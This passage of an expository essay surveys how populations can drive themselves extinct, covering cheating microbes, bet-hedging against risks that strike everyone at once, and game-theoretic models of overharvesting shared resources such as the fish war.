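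In 2001 and 2002, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested what happens when such cheaters spread. They mixed each of three genetically distinct cheaters with cooperators, at frequencies from 1% to 99%, as Velicer's laboratory describes in *MyxoEE-2*. The mixtures went through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation on plates. Some cheaters persisted alongside the cooperators because they lost their advantage as they became common. Others caused the population to crash and died out themselves, while cooperators survived. In some mixtures, both cheaters and cooperators died out. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, a news report on follow-up work published in 2006, says that most mixtures went totally extinct, a worse outcome than the laboratory's own summary describes.

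Selection was clearly at work here, since cheaters rose from 1% by leaving more spores than their neighbours. But the cheaters had evolved in the laboratory, and the researchers put them with cooperators they could exploit and kept the populations well mixed. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, paired nine wild strains from distant places in every combination. In most pairings each strain harmed the other, and spore production fell, sometimes to zero, though these strains would rarely meet in nature. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) found that a poor diet before starvation can reduce or prevent cheating, so laboratory cultures raised on rich food may overstate how common it is.

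Yeast shows a milder version of the same problem. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars. Most of these sugars drift away to other cells, including cheaters that don't make the enzyme. In a 2013 experiment by Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore, populations with more than 90% cheaters could survive in stable conditions. When the researchers made conditions deteriorate quickly, only one of six mixed populations adapted, according to MIT News' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*. Cheating had left too few enzyme-makers for the others to withstand the shock.

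A bacterial population has also driven itself extinct without any demonstrated role for selection. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1% glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours, no cells were left that could form colonies within the next two days. With enough added buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the bacteria survived.

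Oddly, growth itself endangered the bacteria in this experiment. With an intermediate amount of buffer, cultures that started dense died and cultures that started sparse survived, which is the opposite of an Allee effect. Less sugar saved the bacteria, as did moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, because each slowed their growth. When Ratzke and colleagues moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium every day, the populations with intermediate buffer swung between high and low numbers instead of dying out.

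They then looked at 119 other soil bacteria and tested the 21 that changed acidity strongly. Five of the 21 killed themselves off with little buffer but grew with more, and another four grew less well with little buffer. Self-poisoning therefore occurs in more than one strain, though these 21 were chosen as the most likely to do it. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that selection may have produced the trait, since a cell that burns glucose quickly gains at the expense of slower neighbours. They did not set fast and slow strains against each other, so the experiment shows how a population can destroy itself but not how the trait evolved.

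A closer test of selection used a fungus that infects and kills aphids. In *Manipulating multi-level selection in a fungal entomopathogen reveals social conflicts* (2024), researchers passed the fungus through seven rounds of infection under different regimes. One regime favoured whatever multiplied best inside a host. Four of its replicate lines went extinct because they could no longer infect aphids within seven days. Cheats that outgrow their neighbours but contribute nothing to infection would have this effect, though the extinctions alone do not prove that cheats caused them. Six lines in a different regime also died out, but from bacterial contamination.

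All these extinctions took place in flasks, on plates or in captive insects. None of them ended a species.

### Why extinct cases are hard to identify

Outside the laboratory, competition often makes a population worse off without killing it. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko distinguish two kinds of tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's name for the ruin of a shared resource by its users. In a collapsing tragedy, competition or free-riding continues until the resource is gone, and a population that cannot live without it dies out. In a component tragedy, competition stops escalating before that point, leaving everyone worse off but alive. Plants that grow tall to shade one another are a standard example.

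Selfishness in social insects can harm a colony or destroy it. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is good for the colony, but enough become workers to keep it going. In the Cape honey bee, workers can stop helping and lay their own eggs until the colony collapses. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko tabulate more than two dozen possible tragedies across the living world, but only two are collapses. One involves cheating microbes, and the other is a theoretical prediction about fish in which large males win mates despite low fecundity.

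That count is not good evidence that collapse is rare, because a collapsing tragedy removes the population a biologist would have studied, while a component tragedy leaves it in place. Fossils rarely help, since they can show that a species vanished but not why. The giant antlers of the extinct Irish elk look like a trait that competition between males pushed too far, but Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues call the antlers' role in its extinction "far from certain".

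Evolutionary suicide would be hard to confirm even in a living population. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review, explains why it is difficult to show in the wild that evolution has saved a population. Extinction is partly due to chance, so researchers need many replicate populations. They have to follow these for many generations, and they cannot hold the weather, predators or disease constant. Showing that evolution has doomed a population is difficult for the same reasons.

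Comparisons between species offer indirect evidence. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues cite studies that associated extinction risk with intense competition between the sperm of rival males in birds, and with large genomes, which tend to hold more DNA that spreads at its host's expense. These associations could have other causes. Recent evidence on sexual selection, meaning competition for mates, is also mixed, and suggests that a trait that visibly harms a population may also protect it. Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, sequenced the genomes of beetles from populations that had evolved under stronger or weaker sexual selection. Stronger selection left fewer harmful mutations, and their number predicted a population's risk of extinction. In a 2025 experiment on mites, *Fighting Through the Heat*, one treatment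 gave populations an early survival advantage, which they had lost by the last generation. The proposed explanation is that competition between males kills some mites but also weeds out harmful genes, and that in small populations this benefit can at least make up for the deaths.

None of these studies documents selection on a species' own members driving the whole species extinct in the wild. The models show that this can happen under stated conditions, and the microbial studies show that it can happen to real populations. How often it happens in nature is unknown.

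### The brakes

If selection favours ever-greater appetite, there must be a reason life persists. The simplest is that most traits have drawbacks. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, one more unit of harvesting raises a mutant's growth rate by eN, which falls from 0.61 at s = 3 to 0.39 at s = 4 because the resource is scarcer. If that extra unit also raised the mutant's death rate by more than eN, selection would stop favouring more harvesting. This would have to happen before s passed 4.283 to prevent extinction.

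Diminishing returns work in a similar way. A bird with an enormous territory can't fly fast enough to use all of it, so it gains little by fighting for more. A shrinking population can also reduce the reward for selfishness. Some bacteria make less of the poison they use against rivals when few other bacteria are nearby.

Relatedness also limits the spread of cheats, and *Microbial Primer* (2024) describes the experimental evidence for this as very repeatable. Cooperators win and cheats disappear when researchers keep microbes in groups of close relatives, but cheats win when they mix unrelated cells.

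Policing directly reduces the benefit of cheating. Worker bees and wasps eat eggs that other workers have laid, so workers gain little by laying them. *Myxococcus* can evolve something similar. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024), continued exploitation by one kind of cheater led to a cooperator strain that suppresses it, probably with an inhibiting chemical. But individuals can benefit from leaving the policing to others, so policing is easiest to explain when it is only a small burden, as when the police can eat the eggs they remove.

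In other cases, the same gene affects both cooperation and reproduction. In a social amoeba, cells that don't help build the stalk also lose the ability to become spores, so this form of cheating gives them no advantage. A chance mutation can also rescue a population. In one of the collapsing *Myxococcus* mixtures, a single mutation turned a cheater into a new cooperator, called Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperators, and its cheating parent strain could not exploit it.

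Division into local populations limits the damage when these brakes fail. A cheater that destroys one group dies with it, and survivors from elsewhere can recolonise the site. Separation can also help cooperators resist cheaters from other populations. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* (2022) reports that *Myxococcus* cooperators that had evolved apart from a cheater's ancestors could resist it. However, Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann found that evolutionary suicide could still occur in a model of linked local populations.

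The broadest brake is selection among species, and it can work even if no species kills itself outright. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues model two species that share resources. Members of one species can divert effort from reproduction to fighting each other, and z is the share they divert. A mutant's advantage over its neighbours is proportional to

(z′/z)^a × (1 − cz′),

where a is the incentive to fight and c the personal cost. Selection within the species stops at z = a/[c(1 + a)]. With a = 0.1 and c = 1, this is about 0.09, and a species living alone becomes only slightly less numerous. With a peaceful competitor present, the same species goes extinct before it even reaches that level.

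They then simulated many species with different incentives. When each species lived alone, the median incentive among survivors was about half the starting value, 1.65 compared with 3.46. When species competed, it fell to 0.63. The remaining species were less selfish because the more selfish ones had died out. They also acknowledge a rival explanation, that incentives in nature are seldom strong enough to cause extinctions, which would also make living species look restrained.

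DeLong, Coblentz and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for the Stability Selection Mechanism in a Live Predator–Prey System*, observed a related process in single-celled predators and prey. Whether a predator and its prey could persist together depended on the prey's genes. As unstable pairs died out in some subpopulations, the traits of the whole population changed. Local extinctions can thus change which traits remain in a population, even if those traits didn't help the individuals that carried them.

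### A single connected population

Some of these brakes would still work in a species whose members all mix and share the same resources. Personal costs and diminishing returns act on each individual, wherever it lives. Policing works if it reaches everyone. A fall in numbers helps only if it also eases the harm. It would not have helped Ratzke's bacteria, whose acid remained as they died, or a consumer whose food had already dropped below the density at which it can recover.

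Relatedness gives much weaker protection, because restraint in using something the whole species shares benefits strangers as much as kin, as the Frodo gene's sacrifice does. Local extinctions give none, because there are no separate populations left to recolonise from. The sex-ratio distorter is therefore much more dangerous to Yudkowsky's imagined single population of mice than to real mouse populations.

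Selection among species cannot save a species either, because it works through the extinction of some species. It may, however, have left the survivors with useful inherited defences. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko expect living organisms to resist the most common kinds of cheating, because populations without such resistance have already gone extinct. That is a reason for some confidence about old threats, but it is little evidence of how a species would fare with a trait or environment it has never encountered.

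Selection for safety may weaken as a population grows. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) simulates populations that can evolve between a strategy with the fastest average growth and one with the lowest risk of extinction. Small populations evolved towards safety, and larger ones towards maximum growth. The model concerns changing environments rather than shared resources, so it doesn't show that large populations destroy themselves. A large population also has more chances to produce a rescuing mutant like Phoenix, but the mutant has to appear before the crash and spread faster than the type causing it.

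## Extinction because every rational agent makes the same choice

In evolutionary suicide, the cheat or the greedy consumer gains at its neighbours' expense. A population can also die out when its members do each other no harm. If they face the same decision with the same information and the same goal, and all reason correctly, they will all pick the same action. An event that makes this action fatal then kills them all. The risk of an event that strikes at once everyone who made the same choice is called aggregate risk. Under independent risk, chance affects each individual separately, so some members of a large population will almost always escape.

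### Nests in the valley

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each animal breeds once, and its young inherit its way of choosing. Three in four generations are sunny, and the rest are rainy. In a sunny generation, parents in the valley raise three young each, while the heat kills every brood on the plateau. In a rainy generation, floods drown every brood in the valley, while parents on the plateau raise three young each.

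An animal that wants as many young as possible should always nest in the valley, where it can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 young, compared with 0.75 on the plateau. But the first rain wipes out every family that follows this rule. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, the always-valley type grew from ten animals to 15,943,230 over thirteen sunny generations in a row, which had only about a 2% chance of happening, and then died out when it rained in the next generation.

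To see which type does best, let f be the share of a type that nests in the valley. A sunny generation multiplies its numbers by 3f and a rainy one by 3(1 − f). Over a long time about three-quarters of the generations are sunny, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is

μ(f) = 0.75 log(3f) + 0.25 log[3(1 − f)].

This is the expected logarithm of growth, E[log]. Exponentiating it gives the geometric mean, the right average for quantities that multiply from one generation to the next. At f = 1 the second term is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, so the geometric mean is zero. The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, at 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), so f = 0.75.

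| Share in the valley (f) | Expected young per parent | Geometric mean growth | Simulated number after 25 generations, from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | 1.56 | 7,203,495 |
| 1.00 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated types had different runs of weather, so luck affects the last column. The top row shows that the ordinary average can be misleading, because these animals have more than one young each on average and their type still dies out.

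The result changes if each nest has its own weather. Three-quarters of valley nests then succeed in every generation, and the always-valley type grows by a factor of 2.25, faster than any other. Individual luck matters little in a large population. The biologist John Gillespie showed in the 1970s that when offspring numbers vary mainly within a generation, the strength of selection against that variation is inversely proportional to population size, as Schreiber (2015) recounts in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*.

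The losses must also be severe. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) derives a general condition: mixing grows fastest only if neither choice is clearly better by the average ratio of their offspring. If the right site gave two young and the wrong site one, the always-valley type would grow fastest, and rain would only stop its growth for a generation. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) let rewards add up within each group, so a failed gamble cannot end a lineage. When 1,000 random strategies competed in their simulations, the winners tended to seek risk.

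### Hedging in nature and in the laboratory

In biology, bet-hedging means giving up some average success so that success varies less between generations. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* distinguishes a conservative form, in which every individual has a trait that is tolerable in most conditions, from a diversified form, in which different individuals suit different conditions. Desert annuals are a well-known example of the diversified form. If all of a plant's seeds sprouted in the same spring, a drought could kill them all, so some stay dormant for a year or more. Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2010), in *Exclusion rules, bottlenecks and the evolution of bet-hedging*, reported that bet-hedging evolved from scratch in laboratory bacteria.

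People sometimes mix their choices even when they have no reason to. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best policy is to guess heads every time, but many people guess heads about 70% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and they have also found it in ants, bees, fish and pigeons. Brennan and Lo suggest it is a remnant of selection under aggregate risk.

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested this idea in *To maximize or randomize?* by asking 82 volunteers to guess, 200 times each, which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70% of the time. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, and a wrong guess earned nothing in one version and one dollar in the other. If the money were offspring, mixing guesses between the two stars would produce the fastest growth in the first version, and always guessing the more common star would do so in the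 second. The volunteers did mix more in the first version, although mistakes cost them more there. But those who wrongly believed they had found a pattern in the sequence also mixed more. Some people were probably trying to predict the sequence, so the result is consistent with the evolutionary explanation but doesn't show that it is correct.

### The two ferries

Kuhle makes the argument directly about rational agents, using the example of passengers who choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. Every rational passenger boards the well-maintained ferry, while some irrational passengers board each. If the well-maintained ferry happens to sink and the leaking one doesn't, only irrational passengers survive.

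In the formal model, agents choose between actions A and B in every period. With probability P, which is above one half, A is the right choice and everyone who chose B dies. Otherwise B is right and everyone who chose A dies. An agent of type φ picks A with probability φ, independently of the others. Kuhle's Proposition 1 states that the types at both extremes eventually die out with certainty, while some members of every type in between survive. The proof takes three steps:

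1. Rational agents (φ = 1) always choose A, because it gives each of them the best chance of survival, P. They live or die together, so the chance that any of them is alive after t periods is P^t, the same as for a single agent. This goes to zero as t grows. With P = 0.9, it is 12% after 20 periods and 0.5% after 50.
2. Agents who always choose B (φ = 0) also live or die together, and their chance is (1 − P)^t, which goes to zero faster.
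3. An agent of a type in between survives a period with probability Pφ + (1 − P)(1 − φ), which is lower than P. But a share φ of the type survives if A is right and a share 1 − φ if B is right. Some members therefore survive in either case, with probability P + (1 − P) = 1.

The passengers' interests don't conflict, because the sound ferry is just as safe however many of them board it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player's choice hurts the other.

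The third step relies on an infinite number of agents. Kuhle's model has no births, so a finite group of mixers shrinks every period until none are left. With P and φ both at 0.9, a million mixers would typically shrink to one after about 43 periods. Mixing protects a type in the long run only if survivors reproduce fast enough to replace the dead, as the animals in the nesting example do.

Kuhle's second model, of a capital market, shows why agents may not solve the problem by each spreading their own risks. Every asset's return is the sum of a market return and a random return specific to that asset. Rational fund managers buy a little of everything, which cancels out the asset-specific risk but leaves the market risk, so they all hold the same portfolio. Suppose, for illustration, that the market return has a standard deviation of 1, each asset-specific return has one of 2, and a fund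 closes if its return is more than 2 below average. A diversified fund then has a 98% chance of staying open, compared with 81% for a fund that holds one random asset. But if the market return is 3 below average, every diversified fund closes, while about 31% of the single-asset funds stay open.

### From a type to a whole species

In both models, the rational type dies and other types carry on. The species dies out only if the other types have already disappeared when the bad state arrives, which is most likely when bad states are rare.

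Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 0.001 probability of being bad. Maximisers always choose the action that is safe in good generations and fatal in bad ones. Randomisers choose it half the time and otherwise choose an action with the opposite outcomes. In a good generation, randomisers therefore survive at half the rate of maximisers. The two types start in equal numbers, and the population returns to one million after each generation.

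After ten good generations there are 1,024 maximisers for every randomiser, which leaves just under 1,000 randomisers. If the bad state occurred then, about half of them would survive and could rebuild the population. After 20 good generations the ratio is over a million to one, so about one randomiser is left. The chance of 20 good generations in a row is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. On average the bad state first occurs after 1,000 generations, and by then the species almost certainly consists only of maximisers, so it dies out in a single generation.

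Selection has removed the cautious individuals who might have survived the disaster, because caution reduced their reproduction during the many generations before it. More generally, risk-prone strategies can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations if very bad outcomes are rare enough (Stearns 2000).

Simulations with less drastic assumptions show the same sequence. *Alternative responses to rare selection events* (Haaland and Botero, 2019) models up to 5,000 birds that nest in reeds. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, and floods destroy every nest below a certain height. In a dry year, a bird that nests just above flood level raises 60% as many chicks as one that nests on the ground. Extinction was relatively common when floods came in 5% of years, each flood hit the whole population, and birds bred only once or twice in their lives. During long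 dry spells, low nesters displaced high nesters, and the population could not recover from the next flood.

Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, found a similar result for microbes that switch at random between two forms. Occasional disasters kill every cell of one form. In the simulations, populations of fast switchers almost always contained both forms and rarely died out, while populations of slow switchers always died out eventually. But when disasters tended to hit the same form several times in a row, slow switchers won in mixed populations because they produced fewer cells of the vulnerable form. This left them with fewer survivors when a disaster hit the other form. Libby and Ratcliff call this a new form of evolutionary suicide.

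### A type that strays once in a thousand

The illustration compares maximisers with a weak competitor. Choosing the alternative half the time is far too much insurance against an event that happens once in a thousand generations. By the growth formula, the best share of choices to give the alternative is one in a thousand, the same as the probability of the bad state.

Suppose the maximisers compete instead with a type that strays from the usual choice once in a thousand decisions. This type loses only 0.1% of its members in a good generation. If the two types start with equal shares, it still has about 269,000 members after 1,000 good generations. If the bad state then arrives, about 269 of them will have strayed and will survive. The expected number of strayers falls below one only after about 6,900 good generations, and the chance of going that long without a bad state is roughly 0.1%.

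The survivors all belong to the straying type, so the species is better protected than before. A new maximiser could appear by mutation, but its advantage is so small that its descendants would need almost 14,000 good generations to make up half the population. The chance of such a run is about one in a million.

Mutation can protect even a population of maximisers. In the first illustration, if one birth in 100,000 produced a half-and-half randomiser, there would be about 20 randomisers at any time, and about ten would survive a bad state. Brennan, Lo and Zhang (2018), in *Variety Is the Spice of Life*, prove that with steady mutation no type disappears from a very large population, because the successful types keep producing the others. The best rate of mutation depends on how changeable the environment is.

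These defences need large populations. In a population of 1,000, a type that strays once in a thousand times has no strayers in more than a third of generations. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) likewise finds that selection favours hedging against a rare event only if the population is large enough. A second disaster soon after the first is also dangerous. If the 269 survivors had three young each and the next generation also met a bad state, there would be no strayers among the young nearly half the time.

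A high geometric mean fitness does not guarantee survival either. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 in which good and bad years were equally common. A hedging type, which had the higher geometric mean, multiplied by about 0.8 every year, while a specialist multiplied by 1.0 in good years and 0.6 in bad ones. The hedgers survived more often for the first 30 generations, but after 40 the specialists survived slightly more often. Both types were shrinking, so only a run of good years could keep a population going, and this could help only the specialists because the hedgers shrank at the same rate every year.

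### What the agents want

Whether the agents who die out are rational depends on their goals. Kuhle's agents want only to survive as individuals. By that standard they make no mistake, since each chooses the option that gives it the best chance of survival. An agent that wanted its lineage to continue could reasonably choose otherwise. If every other animal nests in the valley, one that moves to the plateau expects fewer young, but if it rains, its young will be the entire next generation.

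In the nesting example, the best mix has three-quarters of the animals nesting in the valley. The average number of young is then 2.25 in a sunny generation and 0.75 in a rainy one. A valley nest produces 3/2.25, or 1.33, times the average in sun, and a plateau nest produces four times the average in rain. Multiplying each figure by the probability of that weather gives exactly 1. An animal that wanted the largest expected share of the next generation would therefore have no reason to prefer either place.

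William Cooper and Robert Kaplan saw such mixing as altruism, because individuals accept fewer expected offspring and the population benefits, as Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) explain in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*. Alan Grafen instead proposed a measure of fitness that reflects the growth rate of survivors, and by that measure the individual may not be sacrificing anything.

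Rationality alone doesn't require anyone to care about long-run growth. Paul Samuelson made this point against writers in finance who recommend that investors maximise the geometric mean of their returns. He argued that this is best only for people who value each doubling of their wealth equally.

Adding a completely safe option to Kuhle's model makes it clearer that extinction depends on the agents' goals. Rational agents who want to survive choose the safe option and never die out, although they may become a tiny minority if successful risk-takers have more children. Those who want as many children as possible may all take the same gamble every time, in which case they eventually die out together.

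### Could they agree to diversify?

A rational agent in Kuhle's model has no reason to randomise alone, but a group could agree to split between the two options. In the illustration, a million maximisers could draw lots to pick 1,000 who would take the alternative. Each agent's chance of dying in that generation would rise from 0.1% to about 0.2%, but some agents would survive whatever happened. Agents who value their species' future even modestly might accept this.

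After the draw, the 1,000 losers face a 99.9% chance of death, and each could cut it to 0.1% by breaking the agreement. The plan therefore needs either enforcement or agents who care more about the species than about their own lives. It would be much easier to carry out if the losers only had to accept an inconvenience, such as living in a remote place.

Agents who understand that they all reason alike could adopt the lottery without discussing it. A functional agent, which considers what would happen if everyone with its decision procedure acted the same way, could choose to stray with probability 0.001. But it would do so only if it valued the group's survival. If it cared only about its own life, the best common policy would still be never to stray.

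### How often everyone is exposed

A shared choice can kill a whole species only if the disaster reaches every member and spares none of those who chose wrongly. Under Haaland and Botero's formula for long-run growth, even a few survivors make a large difference. Let p be the probability of a disaster and s the share of the population that it reaches. If the exposed individuals leave no offspring, a type that ignores the danger grows at (1 − s)^p times its normal rate. With p = 0.001 and s = 1, this multiplier is zero. If the disaster misses one individual in 10,000, the multiplier is 0.99. In a population of one million, 100 individuals would be left even if none had hedged.

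Most species are spread over places with different weather, predators and diseases, so few disasters reach all their members at once. Okabe and colleagues find that a population is much more likely to survive if its members disperse and experience different histories, and in Libby and Ratcliff's model, separate subpopulations reduce the risk of extinction. Individuals who choose later can also see what happened to those who chose earlier and avoid the same mistake. Rational agents can have different information, so they need not all reach the same conclusion. Exact copies, such as AI systems that share one model, would have less of this protection.

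These extinction results all come from models, and none is a documented case of a species dying out because its members made the same choice. But a long history of surviving local disasters is weak evidence that a species would survive a global one. In Haaland and Botero's simulations, populations evolved to ignore floods altogether when floods usually hit only some nests. They did well until floods suddenly began to reach more of the population, which made them highly vulnerable to extinction.

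## Shared resources: when rational use ends in exhaustion

A common-pool resource is open to many users, and whatever one user takes is lost to the rest. Garrett Hardin argued in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* that people who use such a resource freely will ruin it. In his example, each herder on a shared pasture keeps the whole gain from adding a cow, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing.

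Suppose there are ten herders. An extra cow is worth 1 to its owner, but the grass it eats reduces the herders' total payoff by 2, or 0.2 each. The owner gains 0.8 by adding a cow, whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

Hardin's argument leaves out two things that matter for extinction. Grass grows back, so overgrazing may leave a poor pasture rather than a bare one. Herders can also look ahead, and one who will need grass next year has a reason to leave some now, even if the neighbours' cows will eat part of it. Elinor Ostrom's studies of real commons showed that Hardin also underrated people's ability to agree on rules.

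### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two parties fishing the same stock, which regrows, with each considering how its catch will affect later catches. *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2007) gives the solution for any number of users.

The stock at the start of a season is x, measured so that an unfished stock settles at 1. Each of n users takes a catch c, leaving a stock of y. By the next season, this has grown to y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. A user values a catch at log c, so each doubling of the catch adds the same benefit. Each user values next season's benefit at β times this season's.

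In equilibrium everyone takes a fixed share of the stock. A stock that is 1% larger therefore raises a user's catch by 1% this season, α% next season, α²% in the one after, and so on. Adding these up with discounting shows that a stock x is worth A log x plus a constant, where

A = 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + … = 1/(1 − αβ).

A user picks the catch that maximises log c + αβA log y, knowing that each fish caught reduces y by one. At the best catch, 1/c = αβA/y, which gives y = c × αβ/(1 − αβ). The whole stock is x = nc + y, so the share that the users leave is

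y/x = αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ).

If they managed the stock jointly, they would leave a share αβ of it, regardless of how many of them there were. The table shows the long-run results for α = 0.5 and β = 0.95.

| Users | Share left each season | Long-run stock | Catch per user | Catch per user under joint management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.083 | 0.0076 | 0.025 |
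| 100 | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.00009 | 0.0025 |

A hundred users each catch about a twenty-eighth of what they could have had. They all foresee this, but if one user leaves a fish in the water, someone else will probably catch it or its young.

The stock shrinks as users are added but never reaches zero, because in the model a small stock regrows extremely fast. If a stock of 1 represents a million fish, then with 100 users about 80 fish survive each harvest and multiply to almost 9,000 by the next season. No real fish population could sustain this growth at any density. With more than about 900 users, the formula leaves less than one fish after each harvest.

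The overuse result holds more generally. Antoniadou and colleagues prove that each added user raises total harvesting in all games of this kind that have a single equilibrium in which everyone takes the same fixed share. Random good and bad seasons do not change the shares when utility is logarithmic. When regrowth becomes uncertain, users who are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies take less, and users who are less risk-averse take more.

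Knowing about a threat to the resource doesn't solve the problem either. Fesselmeyer and Santugini (2009), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common Resource under Environmental Risk*, model a resource whose regrowth may be permanently weakened by an outside event. Users harvest less in response, but they cut back less than a joint manager would because each ignores the danger its catch creates for the others. If the event would instead lower the quality of the fish, users harvest more while the fish are still good.

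### From a small stock to none

Extinction becomes possible once there is a limit to how fast a small stock can grow. Suppose that whatever the users leave grows by a fixed proportion g each season. This amounts to setting α = 1 in the fish war and multiplying the stock by 1 + g, which doesn't change the shares that users take. From one season to the next, the stock is then multiplied by

(1 + g)β/(n − (n − 1)β).

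This is below 1, so the stock dwindles towards zero, whenever

g < n × (1 − β)/β.

The fraction (1 − β)/β is the users' discount rate, the return they require for waiting a season. In this model, the resource dies out if its growth rate is lower than the number of users times their discount rate. With β = 0.95, the discount rate is about 5.3%. A stock that would grow by 50% a season without harvesting can support nine users, but it shrinks by 1.7% a season with ten and by 27% with twenty. Twenty users would reduce a million fish to one in about 44 seasons, while a single owner with the same patience would let the stock grow.

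The formula is a reasonable guide to a stock that is already too sparse for crowding to matter, although no stock can grow at a constant rate forever. *Extinction in Common Property Resource Models* (2014), by Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger, gives a condition for extinction that depends on the same three things: regrowth, the number of users and their impatience.

With n = 1, the formula implies that even a sole owner will exhaust a stock that grows more slowly than the owner's discount rate. Colin Clark had reached a similar conclusion in 1973 for an owner who only wants profit. Suppose that a whale population can grow by at most 4% a year and that money earns 8%. An owner who kills all the whales and invests the proceeds earns more than one who waits, as long as even the last whale sells for more than it costs to catch. Under these conditions, private ownership alone would not prevent the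 whales' extinction.

Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that Clark's conclusion depends on his assumption that the owner's benefit is proportional to the harvest. If each extra fish is worth less than the one before, the outcome also depends on how many fish there are at the start. An impatient owner exhausts a small stock but may harvest a large one sustainably.

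Patience may not help, however, if the species has a minimum viable stock, below which deaths exceed births. Cropper proves that a sole owner will then choose extinction at any discount rate if the stock starts close enough to the minimum and harvesting below it remains profitable. Just above the minimum, the stock grows so slowly that the owner would have to wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest.

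Suppose the number of animals above the minimum grows by at most 5% a year. Going from 10 above the minimum to 10,000 above it then takes at least 138 years, and an owner with a discount rate of only 3% values a profit that far off at less than 2% of its size. The population can die out even if the last few animals are prohibitively expensive to catch, because the owner only has to push it below the minimum. Cropper points out that open access may have brought the stock so low. Giving it to a single owner at that stage could be too late.

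### Equilibria with more restraint

The fish war's formula assumes that everyone takes a fixed share of the stock, but users could respond to the stock in more complicated ways. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* shows that if the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many equilibria in which users base their harvests only on the current stock. All of them lead to overuse, though some keep the stock close to its efficient level for arbitrarily long periods. Harvesting at full capacity is also an equilibrium if there are enough users, they are impatient enough, or each can harvest enough.

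Users can even take too little. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, construct an example in which rational users leave more of the resource than would be best for them. This could happen, for example, if everyone expects a scramble once the stock falls below some level. No one then wants to push it below that level, even if the level is higher than is best for them. Dutta and Sundaram prove that such equilibria never give users the best payoffs they could have had, but the example shows that competition over a shared resource need not deplete it.

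Users who remember what others did can do better, because they can punish overuse. Suppose ten users in the fish war, again with α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, agree to leave 47.5% of the stock each season, with each user taking 5.25% of the stock. They also agree to a trigger strategy, in which they all go back to the uncooperative shares for good if anyone takes more.

A cheat's best catch is about 28% of the stock, or 5.3 times the agreed amount. Punishment begins the next season, but the stock is still fairly large, so the cheat catches about 1.3 times as much as under the agreement. After that, the cheat catches less than under the agreement, and eventually only about 31% as much. If users with a different β also agree to leave the jointly best share, αβ, cheating is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.62. The threat of punishment is credible because once everyone else has returned to the uncooperative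 shares, each user's best response is to do the same.

*Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* cites a general 1995 proof by Dutta that sufficiently patient users can sustain cooperation. How patient they must be depends on the resource and the number of users. In *Fishing as a Supergame*, Hannesson finds that when fish move freely between users, threats can support restraint only among a fairly small number of users at reasonable discount rates. The number is larger for stocks that migrate from one user to the next, because growth then depends on what each user leaves behind. The fish war model probably overstates the power of punishment, because it uses logarithmic utility, which means that a user whose catch shrinks towards nothing suffers an unlimited loss.

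Punishment also hurts those who carry it out. After someone cheats, all the users would be better off forgiving the cheat and starting again, but if they expect to do that, the threat of punishment no longer deters anyone. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studies this problem in the fish war by asking which agreements would survive the chance to renegotiate.

If the last fish are as cheap to catch as the first, fishers can credibly threaten to harvest the stock to extinction as soon as anyone cheats. This threat may support more restraint than a milder one. But if fishers can't observe each other's catches, they might mistake a bad season for cheating and carry out the threat when nobody has cheated.

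### Populations with competing leaders

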